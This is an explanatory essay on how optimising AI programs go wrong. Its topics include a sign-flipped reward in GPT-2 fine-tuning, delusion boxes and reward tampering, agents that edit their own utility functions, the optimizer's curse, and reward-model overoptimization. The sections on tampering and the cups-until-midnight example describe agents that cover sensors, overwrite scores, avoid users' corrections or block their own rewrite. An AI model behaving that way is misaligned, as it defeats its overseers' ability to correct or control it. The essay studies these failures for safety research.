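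Another test is to improve an outcome and check that its value falls. If a programmer repaints one of three blue cells grey in a forecast, `count_blue` should fall from three to two. For GPT-2, replacing an explicit continuation with a cheerful one should lower −*R*, but in the faulty run this would have raised −*R*. The programmer should read the value just before the optimiser uses it. If the conjecture about the bug is right, the reward model scored text correctly, so a test of the reward model alone would have passed.

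The third test is to log the true value during the first steps. Someone counting blue objects in the room would record 3, 2, 1, 0 for the working robot and 3, 3, 3, 3 for the reversed one. The count must come from outside the program, because a graph of the total that GPT-2's training was raising would have climbed in the faulty run as in a healthy one.

Ziegler and colleagues already had a suitable outside measure. In runs that gathered labels throughout training, they regularly showed labelers two continuations from the original model and two from the current one, and recorded how often the current model won. Two equally good models would each win about half the time. A correctly trained model eventually beat the original 88 per cent of the time on the sentiment task, whereas the faulty model's share would have fallen towards zero. If the models were equally good, the chance of the original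 winning all ten comparisons at a scheduled check would be 1 in 1,024. A rule that stopped training after such a result could have ended the run while the researchers slept. Ziegler and colleagues instead suggest something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker halt the production line, so that any labeler could have stopped the training.

### Whether such a bug could survive in a powerful system

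Some readers of OpenAI's account worried about the same bug in a far more capable system. If its designers had correctly described what people value, one wrong sign would direct it towards whatever people value least. Yudkowsky (2017) had raised this danger in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, two years before OpenAI described its bug. He uses "hyperexistential risk" for outcomes worse than everyone dying quickly. A system that maximises *V*, a complete statement of human values, is very close in design to one that maximises −*V*. He wants designers to keep well away from any design that is so close to one that would cause such outcomes.

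Yudkowsky considers and rejects an obvious patch, which is to give the system the goal *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* makes a piece of paper carrying a certain meaningless string the worst possible event. If the sign of *U* flips, the system fills the universe with these papers instead of bringing about the outcomes people fear most. But while the sign is still correct, the system has a reason to remove *W* from any successor it builds, because *W* is the only thing that makes the papers likely. The GPT-2 run suggests a further problem, which is that the patch works only if both terms flip together. If only *V* flips, the system pursues −*V* + *W*, so it avoids the papers and still seeks the worst outcomes for people. GPT-2's output was so bad because only one term had flipped.

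He prefers to leave the worst outcomes out of the objective. An early system could carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. If it learned from examples, the people labelling them could use the same "bad" label for death and for anything worse. Reversing the sign would then not identify the worst outcomes, because the system would have no description of them. OpenAI's labelers did the opposite on a small scale when they followed an instruction to single out explicit text for low ratings. The drawback is that a system with no description of the worst outcomes cannot choose the lesser evil when every option is bad.

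Others reply that people notice large errors early. A system that learns from scratch with a reversed objective will probably fail to learn anything useful, or will do the wrong thing openly while it is still too weak to stop anyone from switching it off. It would not yet have the skills to deceive anyone. This seems right for a system that starts with no abilities, but GPT-2 could already write when OpenAI added the reward. A more capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A sign could also flip after deployment, when the developers have finished testing.

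Another reply is that a reversed objective leads to the worst outcomes only if the original describes human values almost perfectly. Otherwise the system would pursue something strange, which might still kill everyone. Later experiments make it less clear that the objective itself has to contain the full description. Filan (2025) interviewed Owain Evans about a study in which language models trained on insecure code acted "comically evil" in response to innocuous questions. The training data covered only a narrow kind of bad behaviour, so the models may have drawn on a broader concept of badness they had already learned. However, the study did not involve reversing the sign of an objective, and the models only produced text.

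The reversed sign in the GPT-2 run was obvious to anyone who looked, but it lasted until the end of training because none of the researchers was looking. Developers are more likely to miss errors that leave every sign correct. Lambert describes one in lecture slides on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became sycophantic after an update in April 2025. A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, though expert testers said it "felt off". A direction test would not have caught this. It would catch a reversed sign, but a refactor introduced the GPT-2 bug, so developers need to repeat the test after every code change, even those they expect to make no difference.

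## Finding what the value refers to and whether the program would change it

A loop that searches over outcomes and has every sign correct can still lower a number the designers never cared about. The blue robot's program has no direct access to the room. Light reaches the camera, the camera produces a picture, `count_blue` counts the blue objects in the picture, and the program stores the result in memory. While everything works, the room, the picture and the stored number agree, so "the blue count" could refer to any of them. These meanings differ once the robot can change the picture or the stored number without changing the room.

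### Three loops that all minimise "blue"

Suppose there are ten blue objects in the room, all in view of the camera. The robot can shoot one, cover its lens, or overwrite the stored count with zero.

| Action | Blue objects in the room | Blue objects in the picture | Stored count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot one object | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cover the lens | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Overwrite the stored count | 10 | 10 | 0 |

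Here are three versions of the line that chooses the action:

```
# room loop
carry_out(the a with the lowest count_blue(forecast_room(a)))

# camera loop
carry_out(the a with the lowest count_blue(forecast_picture(a)))

# memory loop
carry_out(the a with the lowest forecast_memory(a)["blue_count"])
```

The room loop compares 9, 10 and 10, so it shoots. The camera loop compares 9, 0 and 10, so it covers the lens. The memory loop compares 9, 0 and 0, so it will not shoot. Covering the lens and overwriting the count tie at 0, and the tie-breaking rule decides between them. A small penalty for battery use would break the tie in favour of whichever action uses less power. Looking further ahead could also break it. If the robot recounts the picture on every pass, a single overwrite lasts for one pass while the lens stays covered, so covering wins unless the program can repeat the overwrite or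 switch off the recount.

All three loops forecast perfectly, so a better world model would not change what any of them chooses. The robot's long record of good behaviour would not distinguish them if shots were the only actions on the list at the time.

The loops differ in what the forecasting function returns and when the counting happens. The room loop runs `count_blue` now, on a forecast of the room. The memory loop looks up the number that the counter will later store in memory, so an action can improve its score by altering the counter or the number. A programmer can identify the loop in a simulator by offering all three actions. If the robot shoots, it has the room loop. If it does anything else, the programmer can remove the option of covering the lens and run the test again. The camera loop will then shoot, because shooting lowers its count from ten to nine, and the memory loop will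 overwrite the count.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies a general form of the lens cover. Its "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before it receives them. At each step, the agent outputs an action for the world and a small program for the box. The box runs that program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent observes only the result. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

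The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen and plans using a weighted average of them. No computer could run one, but they show what a very thorough search would do. Ring and Orseau compare four agents, which differ mainly in what they score. In their notation, higher scores are better.

A reinforcement-learning agent scores the reward that arrives as part of each observation. It can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if every world without a box pays the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

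*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.5, a probability of two-thirds is enough.

A goal-seeking agent gets a score of 1 when its observations satisfy a goal, and that score's weight halves with each step of waiting. Suppose the goal is a picture with no blue in it. The box can show such a picture after one step, while shooting ten objects takes ten steps. Using the box is worth at least *p*/2 and shooting is worth at most 1/1,024, so the agent uses the box once *p* exceeds 1/512. A prediction-seeking agent gets its score for correctly predicting its own inputs, so it programs the box to show something easy to predict.

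Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone most of the time. It scores observations by how many possible environments they rule out, and a picture it has written itself rules out very few. A knowledge-seeking robot would therefore leave its lens uncovered, but it would clear the room of blue only if shooting things happened to be informative. For that reason, Ring and Orseau seem too generous in concluding that this kind of agent may be the best basis for a general AI.

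Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and "arguments", not theorems. All four agents score their history of actions and observations, whereas the room loop scores a forecast of the world itself. The results concern what the number refers to and do not show that every powerful optimiser deceives itself.

They then let the environment read and modify the agent's code. In the special case they work out, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to show zero. The reinforcement-learning agent can have the maximum reward for as long as its code survives, so its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The blue robot with the camera loop is a small version of this. Once the lens is covered, the robot's value can rise only if someone uncovers the lens, so a robot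 that looks far enough ahead will lock the door if that action is on its list.

### Where the score comes from

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) groups the sources of misalignment by where the reward comes from. Programmers may write the reward function in advance, a person may give rewards while the agent runs, or the agent may learn a reward function by interacting with people. The blue robot has different shortcuts in each case. If its counter is written in advance, it could tamper with the lens or the stored number. If a person watches the room and types in a score, the robot could hide blue objects behind a sofa or gain access to the keyboard. If it learns to count from pictures that people label, it could also influence which pictures they see.

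They define misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility and the designers', measured on a common scale, over the histories the agent's own behaviour produces. If a robot only shoots, the count in the picture matches the count in the room, so by this definition it has no misalignment. The counts differ when the robot covers the lens. Designers who compare the two counts on a fixed collection of pictures will therefore find nothing wrong, so they have to compare them in the situations the program would bring about.

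Everitt and Hutter mark their report as superseded by a later analysis of one part of the problem. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. Overwriting the stored count is reward function tampering, and covering the lens is input tampering. Delivering the cracked mug in Rudner and Toner's example is neither, because the robot leaves the scoring process alone and benefits from a gap in the formula.

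Most of the examples are hypothetical, but some are real. In experiments in the 1950s, researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains and gave the rats a button that switched on the current. The rats pressed it so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep. In another case, players found a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that let them run arbitrary code by making certain moves. A capable enough program could use this bug to set its own score.

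### Scoring the future with today's evaluator

The remedy for the overwritten count is an old one. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed it while designing "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that scores outcomes. The agent forecasts the future and scores the forecast with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. Write *S*<sub>t</sub> for the state of the world at time *t* and *θ*<sub>t</sub> for the settings of the reward function at that time. A standard agent choosing at time *k* maximises the expected total of

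*R*(*S*<sub>t</sub>; *θ*<sub>t</sub>),

and the modified agent maximises the expected total of

*R*(*S*<sub>t</sub>; *θ*<sub>k</sub>).

The two formulas differ only in the subscript on *θ*. In the first, the agent can raise its total by changing later settings. The second uses the settings in force when the agent chooses, which no later action can change.

The room loop already has this form, because it applies today's `count_blue` to a forecast. The camera loop has it too, but its robot still covers the lens. So the remedy stops the robot from overwriting the count, but not from tampering with the count's inputs.

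Everitt and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares switch the reward for rocks and the reward for diamonds between −1 and +1. An optimal standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

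An agent that uses its current reward function has no such reason to touch the switches, but its behaviour still depends on how it predicts its own later choices. If it predicts that a corrected reward function would make it gather diamonds, it avoids the user and gathers rocks, because its current function rewards rocks. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, meaning that the agent's preferred plan changes from one step to the next. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current reward function would control all its later choices. It therefore has no incentive to avoid the user, so it lets the correction happen and then gathers diamonds.

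These results require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read it, an agent may have reason to change it, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world and not its own later settings. For the TI-considering agent, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change a setting to see how the user reacts.

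### Keeping the program from fooling its own camera

Everitt and colleagues consider two repairs for input tampering. One is a reward function that reads the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of decisions reliably does the task, then in principle such a function could give reward only while the robot follows that sequence, and covering the lens would stop the reward. But a programmer who could write down the sequence would find it easier to make the robot follow it directly.

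The other repair is to score what the program believes about the world, given everything it has observed. Bill Hibbard proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). A robot that has covered its lens still has a record of ten blue objects, and its model predicts that tape on a lens does not remove objects from a room. It still believes there are ten, so covering the lens gains it nothing. It also has a reason to keep the lens clear, because it needs to see the objects to shoot them.

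This works only if the beliefs are accurate and the evaluator reads them correctly. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives an example of the first condition failing, in which someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The second condition can fail when the world model changes. A model might store 90 per cent confidence that a cell is blue as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterwards. An evaluator built for the old format would then read every belief backwards and reward the opposite behaviour, even though the room had not changed.

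Even with both repairs, someone still has to write an evaluator that describes the task, a problem Everitt and colleagues say their methods leave open. They also leave side effects for later work, and they had not yet turned the principles into practical algorithms or tested them where tampering was possible. They show only that, under the stated conditions, an agent of this design gains nothing by tampering, however capable it is.

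### Three ways to forecast a change of aim

If a program can edit its own code, we need to ask separately which evaluator it uses to score the future and which choice rule it expects to be in use then. The earlier examples did not separate these questions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines three types of agent that differ on these two points. In the paper's model, each action combines something done in the world with a choice of utility function (or policy) for the next step, and the agent can always choose to keep its current one.

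Suppose the blue robot can attach an edit to any shot. The edit replaces `count_blue` with a function that always returns zero. Every action then ties, and we assume the tie-break makes the robot wait. The program adds up the forecast counts over ten passes. If it keeps `count_blue` and shoots one object per pass, the counts run from nine down to zero and total 45. If it makes the edit with its first shot, nine objects remain for all ten passes, and the total is 90.

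| Agent type | Evaluator that scores each later pass | Rule it expects to act later | Total if it keeps `count_blue` | Total if it makes the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in place by then | Today's | 45 | 0 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | Today's | Today's | 45 | 45 | Tie |
| Realistic | Today's | The one in place by then | 45 | 90 | Keeps `count_blue` |

Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove a theorem for each row. For the hedonistic agent, no policy scores better by the agent's own measure than one that immediately adopts a utility function giving everything the maximum value. This also holds if the agent correctly forecasts which rule will act later. For the ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in a self-modification have equal value, so it may damage itself by accident. For the realistic agent, if the initial policy is optimal, every policy it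 later changes into will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. It can still edit its code, for instance to make it run faster.

Hibbard showed earlier that an agent will keep its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that this result also covers ignorant agents, because a strict rule would make the robot in the middle row leave `count_blue` alone. However, the rule protects the ignorant robot only while the options tie. If driving through a puddle would give it a slightly better shot but ruin its circuits, it would drive through, because it would count the better shot but not the damage.

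The theorem for realistic agents assumes that the agent knows which actions modify it and what the modifications do, and it concerns only the utility function. A chess program of this type would not change its goal from winning to "return 1", but it might still change the chessboard software to report a win. Ring and Orseau similarly note that a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, would still use the delusion box. So a reader who has established that a program will keep its evaluator still has to check what the evaluator refers to.

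### The Simpleton's Gambit

A program that keeps its aim will not necessarily preserve itself. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which an agent is offered a larger reward than it could get in any other way, on condition that it makes itself unable to take anything but some default action from then on. An agent that maximises utility accepts, because the reward is the highest available.

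Suppose someone offers to remove all ten objects at once if the blue robot replaces its program with one that only waits. The realistic robot accepts, because it forecasts zero blue on every pass if it takes the offer and a total of 45 if it does the work itself. This outcome suits the designers, who wanted a room without blue and did not need the original program to keep running.

The agent types respond differently to smaller offers. If the visitor removes only five objects, the realistic robot forecasts five blue objects on each of ten passes, a total of 50, and refuses. The ignorant robot forecasts that it will go on shooting after the exchange, so it predicts 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then zeros, a total of 15. It accepts and leaves five objects in the room permanently. The decision also depends on the length of the forecast. With six objects removed, the realistic robot forecasts a total of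 40 over ten passes and accepts, but over twelve passes it forecasts 48 and refuses.

All these forecasts assume that the visitor keeps the bargain. If the offer is false, a robot that accepts will wait among ten blue objects and have no program left to correct the mistake.

### Cups until midnight

The same distinctions settle most of an online dispute about a program whose aim will be replaced. The program considers all its options and takes the one that leads to the most cups, breaking ties at random. At midnight, someone will delete this code and install code that does the same for paperclips. The program knows this, and it could start building a paperclip factory that evening.

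One side argues that an intelligent program would prepare for the new aim or drop the old one, because things it doesn't yet know about may matter far more than cups. The other side replies that nothing in the code would make it do either, and that if building and not building lead to the same number of cups, the program picks at random. In this view, the first side has imagined a different program, one that maximises whatever number a variable called "utility" will hold.

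Suppose it is six in the evening and the program plans for the next twelve hours. It can make 100 cups an hour. The paperclip code will make 30,000 paperclips by six in the morning, or 60,000 if the factory is ready at midnight. The program also has an option that neither side has mentioned, which is to spend an hour blocking the rewrite and then go on making cups. Each cup or paperclip counts as one, and the value is minus the total, so the program takes the option with the highest total.

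| How the program scores its plans | Make cups all evening | Build the factory | Block the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts cups, forecasts the new code (realistic) | 600 | 0 | **1,100** |
| Counts cups, expects to keep choosing for cups (ignorant) | **1,200** | 600 | 1,100 |
| Counts whatever the code in place will count (hedonistic) | 30,600 | **60,000** | 1,100 |

The program in the dispute counts cups, so the third row does not describe it, and the second side is right that it has no reason to build the factory. If the evening's cup production were already over and blocking were impossible, building and waiting would both add zero cups. The program might then build the factory by chance, and an observer could wrongly conclude that it was preparing for midnight.

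But the second side's answer is incomplete if the program can block the rewrite. With the realistic forecast, blocking loses 100 cups in the evening but saves 600 after midnight, so the program blocks the rewrite to get the higher total, just as it would repair a broken machine. It doesn't need to fear change or value its own survival. If the forecast ended at midnight, the total would be 500 cups with blocking and 600 without, so the program would not block the rewrite. To predict whether the program will block the rewrite, we need to know how far ahead the forecast runs, whether it includes the rewrite, and whether any action on the list can prevent the rewrite.

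Everitt and colleagues say their 2016 theorems, which cover changes that an agent makes to itself, do not model someone else changing the utility function. Their 2019 model does, and it gives the same split. The TI-considering agent that walks around the user corresponds to the first row, and the TI-ignoring agent to the second.

A forecast that ignores changes to the program's code is thus a defect when the danger is accidental damage and an advantage when people need to correct the program. It can also waste work. A cup program that predicts it will carry on after midnight may start a three-hour batch at eleven, which the paperclip code will abandon unfinished. Everitt and colleagues (2019) say that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Programmers may already make this choice unintentionally when they pick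 an ordinary learning algorithm. Earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action it actually takes next, take changes to their behaviour into account. Q-learning, which learns as if the action with the highest estimated value will follow, tends to ignore them.

### Whether intelligence would change the aim

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a program's intelligence does not determine its goal. This conflicts with the separate claim that a smart program would drop cups for something more important. The loop supports the thesis in this case. More intelligence gives the program better forecasts of how many cups each option leads to. The program could also discover that people find cups trivial, or even that there are moral truths and none involve cups. Unless such a discovery changes the cup forecasts, it doesn't change which option the program picks.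 Alexander's robot with the intelligent side module kept shooting for a similar reason.

One limit of the thesis is that a program whose world model contains only sixteen coloured cells cannot aim at fair trials, because nothing in its forecasts corresponds to a fair trial. The thesis is also only a claim about which combinations are possible, so it does not imply that a program will keep its goal or that the programs people build will have strange goals.

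Programmers can also write a program for which "there may be something more important than cups" is a good reason to act. Everitt and colleagues describe "direct learning" agents, which treat what users tell them as evidence about an intended reward function that the agents cannot observe. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, if such an agent knows that the user's information is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. A cup program of this kind might treat the planned rewrite as evidence that its owners want paperclips and start the factory that evening. The first side's prediction is therefore right for this program, but only because its code compares options by an estimate of what people want.

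Direct learning has problems too. The agent may seek information in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. It may also ignore a correction that it judges uninformative, and it will judge badly if the designers gave it a wrong model of how people's instructions relate to their wishes. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining direct learning with TI-ignoring planning, so that users can still replace the learning process if it goes wrong.

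A more basic objection is that advanced AI systems may not pursue fixed goals at all. People are the most familiar example of general intelligence, and they revise their aims, hold conflicting ones, and come to care about things they had never heard of as children. None of this seems to stop them from being capable. On this view, a loop with one permanent evaluator is convenient for theorists to study, but arguments about it may not apply to systems that work more like people.

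The usual answer is that an agent has reason to protect its goal, because it will achieve more of that goal if its later self still has it. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the theorem about realistic agents is a formal version of it. But the theorem only shows why an agent would keep its goal if it already scores whole futures by a single utility function. It doesn't establish whether developers or training will produce such an agent, so the challenge remains. The challenge is strongest for systems whose decisions come from a trained network, which may learn to exploit its score without containing any loop of this kind.

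In a handwritten loop, a reader can check from the code whether the evaluator is a constant, whether anything in the program writes to it, and whether the forecasts include such changes. Everitt and colleagues (2016) warn that if designers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns, but the agent is realistic and scores every plan by its current utility function, it will have reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. The original blue robot is not at risk of this. Its `count_blue` stays the same only because no action on its list can edit the file. If a programmer saved a version that counted yellow, the robot would start shooting yellow objects on the next pass.

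## Checking what harder search does when the model is wrong

A loop can count the blue objects in the room itself and still choose badly because its forecasts contain errors. Adding computing time or lengthening the list of actions is often a safe way to improve such a program, but not always. An action can have the lowest predicted value because it is good or because the program has underestimated it, and the more actions the program compares, the larger the underestimates it is likely to come across.

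### Why the lowest forecast is usually too low

Suppose the robot has ten actions that all have a true value of 0. Each forecast misses by a random amount, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any single forecast is right on average, but the lowest of the ten is not. One forecast stays above −1 with probability 0.84, so all ten stay above −1 with probability of only about 0.18. In the other 82 per cent of cases, the winning action has a forecast below −1 and a true value of 0. For *n* actions,

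P(lowest forecast > *x*) = (1 − Φ(*x*))<sup>*n*</sup>,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single forecast is *x* or lower. Averaging over this distribution gives the expected forecast of the winner.

| Actions compared | Expected forecast of the winner | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | −2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | 0 |

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and calculated its size for people who pick the option with the highest estimate from up to ten options. On average, the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value grows slowly with the number of options, *n*, and stays below √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations.

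The curse does not depend on normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which needs only a change of sign to fit a program that minimises. Let *a\** be the action with the lowest forecast and *b* the action with the lowest true value. Then

predicted[*a\**] − true[*a\**] ≤ predicted[*b*] − true[*b*],

because *a\** has the lower forecast of the two and *b* the lower true value. If forecasts are right on average, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less, so the winner tends to turn out worse than its forecast.

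The forecast error is largest when the actions' true values are equal. If three actions have true values one standard deviation apart, the program picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the winner's forecast is too low by 0.54 on average. At three standard deviations apart, the program picks the best one 98 per cent of the time, and the average error falls to 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation.

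Errors that all the forecasts share do less damage than independent errors. Suppose two actions are equally good, and each forecast is equally likely to be too high by one or too low by one. If the errors are independent, at least one forecast is too low 75 per cent of the time, and the program picks an action whose forecast is too low. If the errors always match, the chosen action's forecast is too low only half the time, and its average error is zero.

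In the table above, the robot is disappointed but loses nothing, since every action was equally good. Even when the actions differ, errors of this kind need not make more search harmful. Suppose the true values are normally distributed around a mean *m* with variance *V*<sub>true</sub>, and the errors are independent of them with variance *V*<sub>error</sub>. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that an action with forecast *f* then has an expected true value of

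*m* + (*f* − *m*) · *V*<sub>true</sub> / (*V*<sub>true</sub> + *V*<sub>error</sub>).

If the two variances are equal, half of any predicted improvement is real. Searching harder then still lowers the true value, but by less than predicted. It raises the true value only if the model's largest underestimates are for harmful actions.

### How a rare mistake becomes a certain one

Suppose the robot can now aim its laser at thousands of points. It picks some at random, forecasts the result of firing at each, and chooses the one with the best forecast. The room contains three blue objects. Of every 100 aims, 20 hit a blue object and leave two, 79 hit nothing relevant and leave all three, and one hits a pressurised can. The world model predicts that the can will burst and scorch two blue objects grey, leaving one. In fact the can is full of blue paint, and the burst leaves nine blue objects.

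A random sample of *n* aims includes the can with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, and whenever it does, the robot fires at the can.

| Aims compared | Chance of hitting the can | Average predicted count | Average true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.78 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 5% | 2.26 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.37 | 6.44 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.01 | 8.95 |

A little search helps because the robot finds a blue object more often, and the average true count is lowest at about five aims. From 15 aims upwards, the robot does worse on average than if it had waited, even though the results it forecasts keep improving. Only the number of aims changes in the code, and the world model contains the same mistake throughout. With few aims, the robot is fairly safe because it seldom comes across the can.

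### Exact search and the empty translation

Machine translation allowed an unusually clean experiment, because researchers could compare ordinary search with perfect search on the same model. Given an English sentence, a neural translation system assigns a probability to every possible German sentence and searches for the most probable one. Its value in our sense is minus the logarithm of that probability. Developers could not check every sentence, so they used beam search, which builds a translation from left to right and keeps only the best few partial sentences at each step.

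Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search program that always finds the most probable translation. Each added word lowers a sentence's probability, so the program could discard any partial sentence that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

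| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one partial sentence | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, ten partial sentences | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. This happened most often with long sentences, because each word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one. If a good translation has 20 words with a probability of 0.7 each, its overall probability is about 0.0008, which is lower than that of an empty translation with a probability of 0.001. Beam search usually dropped the empty translation early, while the longer ones were still more probable. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems needed "just the right amount of beam search errors". *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, likewise reports that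 quality peaked at a beam size of ten and then fell as translations became too short.

Compensating for the evaluator's error helped only in part. When Stahlberg and Byrne banned translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the results were only slightly longer than that. Dividing each translation's score by its length produced translations of about the right length, but on the shorter test set they used for this, exact search scored 36.4, still below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. When they removed the length error by giving exact search the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9, higher than ordinary beam search.

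A larger and better system had the same problem, giving the empty translation its highest probability for 25.8 per cent of sentences. All these models are small and old by current standards, so we cannot tell from these figures whether later systems have the same bias.

### Games in which looking further ahead hurts

A program that plans several moves ahead combines many forecasts, and their errors can accumulate. Suppose the opponent has five replies, all of which lose, and the evaluator misjudges any position 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Evaluating the current position directly gives an error rate of 10 per cent. If the program instead looks one move further and assumes that the opponent will choose the best-looking reply, it is right only when it judges all five replies correctly. The probability of that is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent, so looking ahead raises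 the error rate to 41 per cent.

Beal, Nau and Pearl discovered artificial games with this property in the early 1980s. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) describe later research in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. In 2010 Nau and colleagues found that three factors strengthened the effect: many moves to choose from, unrelated values for neighbouring positions, and an evaluator that could give only a few different scores. Most real games don't show the effect, though Nau and colleagues found it in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. In chess as a whole, deeper search was a large part of Deep Blue's success.

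Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether a newer method, UCT, had the same weakness. UCT is the most widely used form of Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind AlphaGo. It adds positions to its tree one at a time, scores each, and rates a move by the average score of the positions beneath it. To test it, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated artificial two-player games with a "critical rate", the probability that a move other than the designated best one throws away a won position. For each setting they ran UCT on 500 games, with search budgets from ten to 100,000 positions.

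With a critical rate of 1, more search made UCT choose the right move less often for every evaluator and exploration setting tested. At 0.9 the effect depended on the other settings, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. In chess, the estimated critical rate was above 0.9 in roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the positions sampled. Whether UCT gets worse with more search in real applications remained an open question.

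This can happen even with a perfect evaluator, because the fault can lie in how the search combines correct scores. Take a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1. The right move leads to a won position and the wrong move to a lost one, a difference of 100 percentage points. One level further down, the shares of won positions after the right and wrong moves are 100 and 50 per cent, then 50 and 25, then 75 and 62.5, so the difference halves at every level. If UCT explores so evenly that most of its tree is deep, the averages for the two moves become almost the same, and the search can no longer distinguish them.

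An opponent can also steer a program towards its errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that combines a neural network with tree search. These adversaries won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it unaided. Extra training against such attacks did not remove the weakness from KataGo's network.

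Search probably failed to protect KataGo because looking ahead helps only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. If the network is wrong about a whole class of positions, a longer line of play within that class ends in another position it gets wrong. The adversary also steered games towards these positions, so their rarity in ordinary play no longer protected KataGo. In the robot's room, this would be like having someone put a paint can wherever the robot is about to aim. Wins against ordinary opponents are therefore weak evidence of how a program will do against an opponent who looks for its mistakes.

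### Optimising against a learned score

In the GPT-2 experiment, text with an almost perfect sentiment score was gibberish. Gao and colleagues later measured how this kind of failure develops as optimisation increases. Asking people to judge every text would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth, with higher scores being better. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then generated *n* responses to a prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score, a procedure called best-of-*n* sampling. Finally, they looked up the gold score of the response they had kept.

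They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original model, which for best-of-*n* is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

This gives 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10.0 for 60,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are positive constants for each proxy. The score rises until *d* reaches α/2β and then falls, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with up to 1,000 responses and then checked its prediction with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with ln *d* in place of the second *d*.

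Larger proxies and more training data gave a higher gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Normally distributed noise could not explain the fall in gold score, for the reason given earlier. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to responses unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

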